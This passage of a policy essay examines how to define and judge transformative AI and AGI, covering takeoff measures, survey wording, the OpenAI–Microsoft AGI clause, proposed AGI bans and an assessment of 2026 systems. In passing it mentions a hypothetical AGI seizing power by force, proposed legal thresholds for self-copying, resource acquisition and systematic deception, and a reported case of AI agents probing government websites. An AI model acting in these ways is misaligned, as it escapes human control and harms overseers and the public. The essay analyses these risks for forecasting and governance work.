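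In Davidson's most extreme case, regulation prevents AI from having any economic effect until an AGI with aims of its own takes power by force. People would see no impact for years and then an enormous one within days, even if the AGI's abilities had improved steadily throughout.

Economists can measure the speed of impact without choosing a growth threshold by comparing how long successive doublings of world output take. If the doubling time fell from 24 years to eight, then to two and then to one, the ratios of each doubling time to the next would be three, four and two. Davidson calls a ratio of four or more fast and a ratio of two or less slow. His best guess was that AI would produce a couple of ratios of three or four, followed by ratios slightly below two.

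By this measure the industrial revolution was neither fast nor slow. In the historical estimates Davidson uses, world output was doubling every 539 years around 1500, every 223 around 1820, every 83 around 1870 and every 33 around 1913. Each doubling time is two to three times shorter than the one before, and the last is about 16 times shorter than the first. If AI sped up growth by the same total amount in steps of the same size, its transition would match the industrial revolution without meeting Davidson's standard for a fast takeoff.

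### Transitions that many systems cause together

Davidson uses "AGI" for either one system or a collection, and says his framework fits a collection of many AIs most naturally. As with models released one after another, each system might add too little to cause a transition alone, so it makes sense to judge them together. Suppose firms adopt 50 separate AI systems for tasks such as bookkeeping, drug discovery and freight, and each raises output by 5%. If the effects multiply, output grows to more than 11 times its original level.

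The difficulty is deciding which systems to count together. If 25 of the 50 systems are language models and the other 25 use different methods, each group multiplies output by about 3.4. If the threshold is a fourfold rise, neither group is transformative, although AI as a whole easily is. Including ordinary software would make the total rise larger still. Anyone who claims that AI caused a transition therefore needs to specify which technologies they count as AI.

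An alternative is to treat transformative AI as a process with no single moment of arrival. On this view, the release of ChatGPT in 2022 might turn out to be the beginning, and only hindsight could show when the process ended. This view is attractive because small changes can add up. If growth in output per person rose from 2% to 4% a year, people would be about 21% richer after ten years than they would otherwise have been, and more than three times as rich after 60.

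Brynjolfsson and colleagues take a similar view in a footnote to the white paper. They expect no sharp boundary in any single indicator and recommend following many at once, including energy use, interest rates and the number of new industries. These indicators would help people see how a transition was developing, but the list does not include a threshold for how much change is enough to count as transformative.

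Treating transformative AI as a process makes it too easy to claim that the transformation is already happening. After the first ten years in the example, no one could tell whether growth would stay at 4% for another 50 years or fall back when AI research stalled. The process should count as a transition only if its total effect is eventually large enough. Forecasters could still estimate when the process will reach a stated size, such as a tenfold rise in output.

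The number of transitions also depends on how one divides up the changes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone cite Robert Ayres, who counted five technological transformations since 1770, each associated with a cluster of technologies. He treated the first two, the large-scale use of coal and the application of steam power to textiles and railways, as equivalent to the first industrial revolution. Karnofsky counts these two as a single transition in his definition.

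### Which transformation comes first

AI could cause several different kinds of transition. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that their order matters about as much for planning as the date of AGI. It sketches three possible paths. The first leads straight to an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI research so quickly that systems soon far surpass people. In the second, an economic boom comes first. In the third, AI changes how people get information and make decisions.

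| Path | What happens first | What the world is like when AGI arrives | What Forethought would prioritise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off rapid improvement | institutions are much as they are now | automating safety research; preparing for a coordinated slowdown |
| Turbocharged economy | AI drives growth in many sectors, some people become very rich and many lose their jobs | AI is a major political issue, governments may struggle to keep up, and different groups may hold power | rules for AI agents; a healthy balance of power among people |
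| Epistemics first | AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate | people may understand their situation much better, or AI may mislead them | checking which tools are trustworthy; plans that need large-scale coordination |

Many people who plan for advanced AI focus on AGI and treat everything before it as a distraction. Forethought regards this as an implicit bet on the first path. The bet makes sense if AGI arrives before weaker systems have time to change much, or if people working on AI risk now would have unusual influence on that path because few others are paying attention. Forethought doubts the first assumption because technology rarely improves in large jumps, so systems short of AGI could probably change a good deal. It also doubts the second because those people often seem badly placed to help when events move that fast.

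Forethought adds that later transitions will have more people, and perhaps a lot of AI labour, working on them, while only people alive now can work on the first. This argument is persuasive for problems that can wait but weaker for those that need decades of preparation. Forethought accepts that some work on later transitions may have to start early.

People may also be able to influence the order. Forethought considers the silent path unusually dangerous and suggests speeding up other uses of AI so that better coordination tools exist before superintelligence. Its *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also proposes building tools for collective decision-making early enough that they are widely used once the explosion is under way. Forethought guesses that changes in how people understand the world and make decisions will come before superintelligent agents, but it is more confident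 that the order matters than that this guess is right.

### How one transition changes the next

An early transition can weaken the institutions that a later one depends on. According to Agrawal and colleagues, Pascual Restrepo's chapter in the same volume implies that labour's share of income eventually approaches zero, so that taxes on wages can no longer fund a government. Suppose wages make up 60% of output and a government taxes them at 25%, so its revenue is 15% of output. If AI then triples output and the wage share falls to 20%, the government collects the same amount as before, but that is now only 5% of output. Unless it finds other taxes, it will have to handle the next transition with that revenue.

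Changes in how people get information could do similar damage. In another chapter, Joseph Stiglitz and Màxim Ventura-Bolet argue that if AI passes on information perfectly, people have less reason to produce it. For example, a newspaper that spends $100,000 on an investigation loses money if AI systems give readers the findings for free, so it stops investigating. Governments would then have less new evidence to analyse when a more powerful AI arrived, even though their tools for analysing it had improved.

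Whether an AGI causes a transition could therefore depend on what happened before it. If decision-making tools had already helped rival governments agree to limit AGI and check that everyone complied, its effects might be small. Without that agreement, it might quickly change who held power. A forecast of AGI's effects has to assume something about the transitions that come before it.

Phrases such as "the transition" and "the arrival of transformative AI" are ambiguous if AI causes more than one transition. Suppose AI tools change how governments make decisions by 2032, an economic boom follows in 2040, and superintelligent systems change who holds power in 2050. Karnofsky wrote "a transition", so any of the three would satisfy Definition 1 if it were large enough, and transformative AI would arrive with the first one that was. Forecasters should still say which transition they mean, because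 someone preparing for mass unemployment needs the 2040 date, while someone worried about a loss of control cares mostly about 2050.

Naming the transition also limits which earlier technologies count as its causes. If the boom would not have happened without the tools of 2032, those tools helped to precipitate the boom as well, and by the same reasoning so did the computers they ran on. Counting everything that followed may therefore make almost any early software transformative. If the question is only about the change in how governments make decisions, that change can be compared with what would have happened without the tools.

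### Whether a smaller transformation has to come first

Under Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definitions, every radically transformative system is also transformative, because it must meet the criteria for the lower level. But a society won't necessarily experience the smaller change first.

A smaller transformation may be a poor sign that a larger one will follow, since history has examples in which one did and examples in which one did not. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that one critical technology began each of the great revolutions, with plant domestication beginning the agricultural revolution and steam power the industrial, although clusters of technologies completed the change. Steam power had limited uses at first and later became part of a much larger transformation. Nuclear weapons changed war permanently but did not lead, at least directly, to a broader transformation.

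Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think a radical transformation could come without a smaller one to warn of it, if AI research made a sudden leap. Forethought's point that technology rarely makes such leaps counts only against a sudden jump in abilities. Even if weak AI comes years before strong AI, their effects may still arrive at about the same time, because adoption lags can shrink. In the earlier example, testing the systems gave six years of warning, while watching the economy gave only one.

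### When another technology causes the transition first

AI might also arrive too late to cause the transition forecasters expected of it. Davidson expects growth to stay steady or slow down unless advanced AI, or one of a few other breakthroughs such as radical biotechnology, speeds it up. If growth accelerates and no other compelling cause is visible, he thinks it would be reasonable to credit AI with the vast majority of it.

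Suppose that in 2040 biologists develop organisms that can cheaply grow most materials and many finished goods, and world growth rises from 3% to 30% a year. In 2045 a company completes an AI that would have had the same effect on the economy of 2020, but growth rises only from 30% to 33%. The AI fails Definition 1 because the transition happened without it. It passes Cotra's test if the baseline year is 2020 but fails if the baseline is 2045, because growth would then have to speed up tenfold again, to about 300% a year. It could also meet the jobs clause of Definition 2.

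Someone who predicted in 2030 that transformative AI would exist by 2045 would be right about AI research but would lose a bet based on Definition 1. To avoid this, the two sides could agree to cancel the bet if another technology caused the transition first. They would then need a way to tell whether the other technology was independent of AI.

That could be difficult, because biologists already use AI in their research. If an AI system had designed the organisms decades before people could have, AI would have precipitated the transition. But someone applying Davidson's rule might see biotechnology as a compelling other cause and give AI no credit. The rule works only if one also asks what made the biotechnology possible.

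Even if the biologists had used no AI, the system of 2045 could still cause a different transition. A government might use it to replace the soldiers and officials who could otherwise refuse orders, and so keep power permanently. Biotechnology would have pre-empted AI's effect on growth, but AI would still cause this change in political power.

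## How to decide whether a definition has been met

When a bet, a payment or a penalty depends on whether a system counts as transformative AI, someone has to decide on a given day, using the evidence available then. Most attempts to write a test for this purpose are about AGI. Transformative AI raises the same difficulties, and its effects also take longer to appear.

### Whether anyone could score the forecast

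In a 2021 essay, Karnofsky wrote that the reports he was summarising dealt almost entirely with "one number", the year by which someone will develop transformative AI. He put the chance of that happening at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

Vinding objected that nobody could tell whether such a forecast had come true. He compared it with the forecasting tournaments for which the psychologist Philip Tetlock is known, where organisers word each question so that the answer will be clear afterwards. The phrase "a new, qualitatively different future" falls far short of that standard, since people could argue about whether many different things fit it. Vinding thought the comparison with the industrial revolution was only slightly better, because it gives no way to measure an effect on the world's course.

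Karnofsky granted that the term was too vague for superforecasters, the people with the best records in such tournaments. But he thought most people could get a good idea of its meaning from Cotra's version, and he was not aware of having implied that it was precise. Vinding disagreed, and thought "transformative AI" was not much clearer than "advanced AI". He had already argued that existing software might meet the definition, so he doubted that readers all understood it the same way. He also asked why a concept unsuitable for superforecasters was suitable for estimating a year, and suggested that forecasters admit the problem at the outset.

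The vagueness matters more when borderline cases make up a larger share of the futures that might count as transformative. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 45% chance that by 2060 almost everyone would say AI had transformed the world, a 45% chance that almost nobody would, and a 10% chance that people would disagree. Her probability of transformative AI by 2060 is between 45% and 55%, depending on how she counts the disputed cases. For 2036, she might give a 5% chance to futures that clearly count and 10% to disputed ones, so her probability is between 5% and 15%. Karnofsky's defence therefore works better for his 2060 figure than for his 10% by 2036, which made the subject seem urgent.

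His wording also adds some borderline cases, because he forecasts something "PASTA-like enough" to qualify without specifying how much like PASTA is enough. He then checks his figures against estimates for other events. One Open Philanthropy report gives AGI an 8% chance by 2036 and 20% by 2100, while another extrapolates from economic history and projects growth above 30% a year sometime between 2043 and 2065. These comparisons are fair for his purpose, which was to show that his view was not too wild to consider, but they can't be used to score his forecast because they estimate different events.

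Karnofsky separates the AI from its consequences. He estimates that if PASTA-like AI appears, there is at least a 50% chance that people will soon stop being the main force in world events. A judge could test AI systems to decide whether PASTA-like AI exists, and assess its consequences later.

### Tasks and occupations in surveys of researchers

Clearer wording does not always produce clearer answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that AI Impacts, a research group, ran in late 2023. The group asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor", which exists when, for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions require only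 that this be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2027 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor | 2037 | 2116 |

The 50% dates for machines doing every task and doing every occupation are 69 years apart. They should be about the same, since occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Grace and colleagues did not know why the dates differed. They noted that the question about every occupation came after questions about particular ones, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made the difficulties more vivid. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

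The wording of the question changed the forecasts more than a year of rapid progress did. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. The researchers answered before AI could work on a task for hours, so their dates are old, but newer AI would not make their answers to the two questions consistent. Quoting a forecast without its question could misstate the date by decades.

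The same name can also cover different tests. In the 2014 survey by Müller and Bostrom, high-level machine intelligence only had to carry out most professions as well as a typical person. An AI that did every job exactly as well as the average worker, at the same cost, would meet their definition but not the one AI Impacts used. The abbreviation HLMI is ambiguous too, because it can also stand for "human-level machine intelligence".

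### Letting a panel decide

Another approach is to name the people who will judge whether the definition has been met. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with a question about AGI in the spring of 2026. To count as AGI, an AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

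People can easily leave out the assumption when they repeat the result. Taken at face value, an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century and a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 if it arrives at all imply only a 40% chance that it arrives by 2050. The date by which AGI is more likely than not is therefore later than 2050.

A panel guarantees an answer, but forecasters then have to predict what the judges will think as well as what AI will do. Suppose 49 of 100 panelists agree in 2044 that AGI exists. If two more change their minds in 2046, that makes a majority and the official date is 2046, even if no important system appeared in between. Members may also become stricter as they get used to AI, or leave and be replaced by people with other views.

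Two of the industry's best-placed judges already disagree about AGI. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people hardly noticed. Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, dismissed such claims as "senseless benchmark hacking" and said the real benchmark was 10% growth in the world economy. They know much the same facts about AI products but differ about which ones count. A written standard, such as the institute's 90th percentile, helps resolve that kind of disagreement more than a vote does.

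A panel could still improve Karnofsky's scientist clause, which requires that a technology be "widely" credited. The clause could instead require 60% of a stated group of economic historians to name the technology as the main driver of the transition by a stated year. This would make it clear whether the clause had been met, even if the historians were wrong about the cause.

### The $100 billion test

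When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, the two companies agreed that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's wording from then on. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but Willison observes that a contract needs a more concrete definition.

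In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a test for AGI based on profit. According to documents described by The Information, a technology news site, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had developed systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* summarises the same report as requiring the systems to actually generate the money. The two versions could give dates many years apart. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so earning $100 billion would have taken a long time. It could have claimed the ability to earn that much far sooner by citing a sales projection, though Microsoft would surely have disputed the claim.

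Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it depends on the market. Suppose an AI system would bring in $200 billion over its lifetime and cost $100 billion to run, leaving $100 billion in profit, just enough to pass. If a rival releases an equally good system and prices fall by a quarter, revenue drops to $150 billion and profit to $50 billion. The AI no longer qualifies, although it can do everything it could before. The reported test also has no time limit, so a modest product that earned $2 billion a year in profit for 50 years might pass.

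Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could originally decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft was said to be worried OpenAI would declare it too early. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any such declaration. Microsoft also secured rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any that came after AGI. But OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue once the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first.

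The panel could only check a declaration, so OpenAI still chose when to make one. OpenAI pays Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, according to Reuters. At $50 billion in annual revenue, declaring AGI a year earlier would save OpenAI $10 billion at Microsoft's expense. The Decoder pointed out that the contract treated AGI as a single threshold, although OpenAI had come to describe the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On that view, the panel would have had to choose one system among many similar ones, with billions of dollars depending on the choice.

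They never had to, because in April 2026, after seven years of trying to define AGI, the companies amended the agreement again to rely on fixed dates instead. Microsoft (2026) announced that the revenue payments would run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that the panel has been dropped and that OpenAI has no duty to announce AGI.

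Amazon may have avoided a similar ruling. In early 2026 it agreed to invest another $35 billion in OpenAI if certain conditions were met, including a milestone that it blacked out in its public filing. GeekWire notes speculation that the milestone was AGI. *Amazon полностью закрыла сделку с OpenAI на $50 млрд* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that Amazon had paid the money ahead of schedule by August, so presumably nobody had to decide whether OpenAI had reached the milestone.

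Reuters compares the AGI clause with catastrophe bonds, which pay out to insurers after disasters. Early bonds had unclear terms, and after a 2008 hurricane a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what the bond covered. Later bonds often depend on something anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. A growth threshold would give transformative AI a similarly observable test, since two people could agree to accept a named agency's figure for world output. But it could miss AI that changes who holds power without raising growth, just as a wind speed threshold can miss a slow hurricane that floods a city.

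### Laws that have to apply before the harm

The parties to a contract can wait for figures to show whether a definition has been met, but a law meant to prevent a catastrophe has to apply before it happens. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* criticises proposals to ban AGI that define it as whatever AI could lead to human extinction. It argues that if the outcome identifies what is banned, a court can apply the rule only after the outcome has happened, by which time there would be no courts.

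The lawyer proposes banning the abilities that would make a catastrophe possible. Other laws already work this way. European regulators can fine a company for poor data security before anyone has stolen any data, and American export law makes it an offence to supply restricted software without a licence, whatever the supplier intended. Nuclear agreements use thresholds such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or a missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. For AI, the lawyer suggests thresholds for abilities such as copying itself without help, acquiring resources on a large scale or deceiving people systematically, but stresses that these are only illustrations.

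The argument is decisive against a rule that depends on what actually happens. It is less decisive against the proposals being criticised, because "could lead to" refers to a possibility, which a regulator could act on in advance. But that possibility is hard to prove. One expert might tell a court that a system had a 10% chance of causing extinction, another might put the chance at one in a million, and the statute would not specify how high a chance was enough. Under a rule against systems that copy themselves to an outside computer in a standard test, the court could check whether the system had done so.

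tsvibt (2024), in *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, asks whether the difficulty of defining AGI would really defeat a ban. Courts apply vague terms all the time. The lawyer replies that society survives if a court confuses murder with manslaughter, whereas one wrongly permitted AI might be fatal. Companies also exploit vague limits when the penalty is only a fine, much as multinationals arrange their affairs to stay just on the legal side of tax evasion. The European Union's AI Act shows how this could happen with AI. It forbids companies to sell or use certain systems but lets them build the same systems internally, and it relies mostly on fines.

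A campaign does not need to be as precise as a statute. *Most “AGI ban” proposals define AGI by outcome* quotes a commenter who gives the example of the American ban on assault weapons. The ban had a simple name, but it defined a forbidden magazine as one that held more than ten rounds or could readily be converted to do so. The paper agrees that campaigners can talk about extinction, as long as lawmakers get a more exact definition.

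Exact rules can also fail to serve their purpose. Researchers at the Institute for Law & AI call this "governance misspecification" and discuss limits on computing power as a proxy that might fail. Suppose a law covers any model whose training takes more than 10^26 operations. If a better method later produces the same abilities with 10^25, the law won't cover systems it was meant to cover. The nuclear thresholds are more durable because physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs. Nobody knows a comparable quantity for AI, so a legislature would have to revise its thresholds regularly.

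*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders Altman and Greg Brockman want AI developers to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence becomes, and to have safeguards in place before each increase. Their proposed rule would rightly apply in advance, but developers would need a shared scale of intelligence and a way to tell, before training a system, where it would fall on that scale.

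Laws that compensate people can safely depend on outcomes. A government could promise every adult a payment in any year when wages fall below half of national income, without deciding whether AI was transformative or even whether it caused the drop. Payments would have to wait for the figures to come out, which would be inconvenient but not disastrous.

### The AI systems of late 2026

AI in late 2026 is hard to judge by these tests because its abilities have risen quickly while the world economy has hardly changed. The verdicts below concern systems with some public evidence of their abilities. Developers also have unreleased models, which may do better.

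| Test | Verdict | Main reason | Could background conditions alone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do the majority of 2016 jobs, or work that earned more than half of wages, unaided at human cost | not met; some dispute over office work | little physical work, and unreliable on long tasks | no |
| AI can do all the research behind a technology that people credit with a transition | not met; disputed | people still direct and correct the research | no, though they decide whether a transition follows |
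| World growth has risen tenfold | clearly not met | growth is near its usual rate | probably not yet |
| World growth would rise tenfold if people used the AI wherever it paid | probably not met; disputed | AI can do too small a share of tasks | unlikely, unless AI research speeds up a great deal |
| The point of no return has passed | probably not; nobody can confirm it | developers and governments can still restrain AI | yes |

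The best case for the jobs clause comes from METR's measurements of the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AI can complete. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, could complete half of the tasks that take a person about three and a half minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports 16 hours or more on the same measure for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and cautions that METR's tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Sixteen hours is two days' work, and a system that can do that much might seem close to doing a job.

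However, a 50% success rate is low for someone's job. If a project had five such tasks in a row, each with an independent 50% chance of success, the AI would complete it without a failure only 3% of the time. The AI could try again after a failure, but someone might have to notice the failure first, and the clause requires the AI to work unaided. Software was also a small part of the work people did in 2016, when more than a quarter of the world's workers were in farming and many others drove, built or cleaned things.

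The clause's wage threshold offers a better argument that AI already meets it. Even so, Korinek and his co-authors estimated that AI could affect 14% of tasks in the US economy in mid-2026, and affecting a task is easier than doing all of it. Cheaper computing would not enable AI to do the rest.

The scientist clause is more seriously in dispute. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) that OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in October,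 many with proofs that a computer can check. Someone could reasonably conclude that AI now does research.

But the clause rules out human help, and the same evidence suggests that AI still needs it. Claude led the work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. People still set priorities for OpenAI's intern, and more than half of the intern's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, according to *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026). In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are a very small sample, but they test judgment about what is worth concluding, which a proof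 checker does not test.

Mathematics is also an unusually favourable field because it needs no laboratory and proofs can be checked. The clause concerns developing a technology, which usually involves building and testing things. If further study shows that a 2026 system could have done all of this unaided, the system might still qualify decades from now, once people have credited some technology with a transition.

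Observed growth is easier to judge. World output grew by a little over 3% in 2025, according to the International Monetary Fund, far below Cotra's threshold of 20 to 30%. Slow adoption is one reason the test fails. AI was involved in only about 1.4% of US work in mid-2026. If it raised productivity in that work by 35%, as in the modest scenario of Korinek and his colleagues, total output would be about half a percent higher, too little to stand out in the statistics. The conditional version of the test shows that adoption is not the only reason.

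Suppose an economy needs its tasks in fixed proportions, and people use AI for all 14% of the tasks it could affect. If AI raised productivity on those tasks by 35%, output would rise by about 4%. If AI did them instantly and for free, output would rise by 16%. Even if that 16% came in a single year, on top of ordinary growth, total growth would only just reach 20% and then fall back. On these figures, the AI of 2026 would not cause a tenfold acceleration even if every firm adopted it tomorrow.

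The other side can reply that the calculation ignores AI's effect on AI research. A model that helps build a much better one might start an acceleration that its own abilities could not sustain. Cotra did expect growth to keep accelerating after a transformative model appeared, which is hard to imagine without better models. But if AI completely took over 26% of research work, the same researchers could do at most 1.35 times as much as before, far short of tenfold, and they would still face the same limits on chips and experiments. At 90%, the maximum would be ten times as much, so the verdict could change soon if the share kept rising as it did between February and August. That depends mainly on what the next systems can do, although a shortage of chips or a pause in training could hold it back.

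The point of no return depends much more on politics than on any of these figures. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September 2026 after its agents had probed government websites. Two months later, its leaders were asking for industry-wide limits. People who want to reduce the risk evidently still have some influence over AI companies. A pessimist could answer that a voluntary pause lasts only as long as the company wants, and that Kokotajlo's definition allows people to lose influence gradually even while companies take such steps. Neither side can prove its case from the AI's behaviour. With the same AI systems, people would have longer to act if governments made the limits binding, and the point of no return could come sooner if every developer abandoned them.
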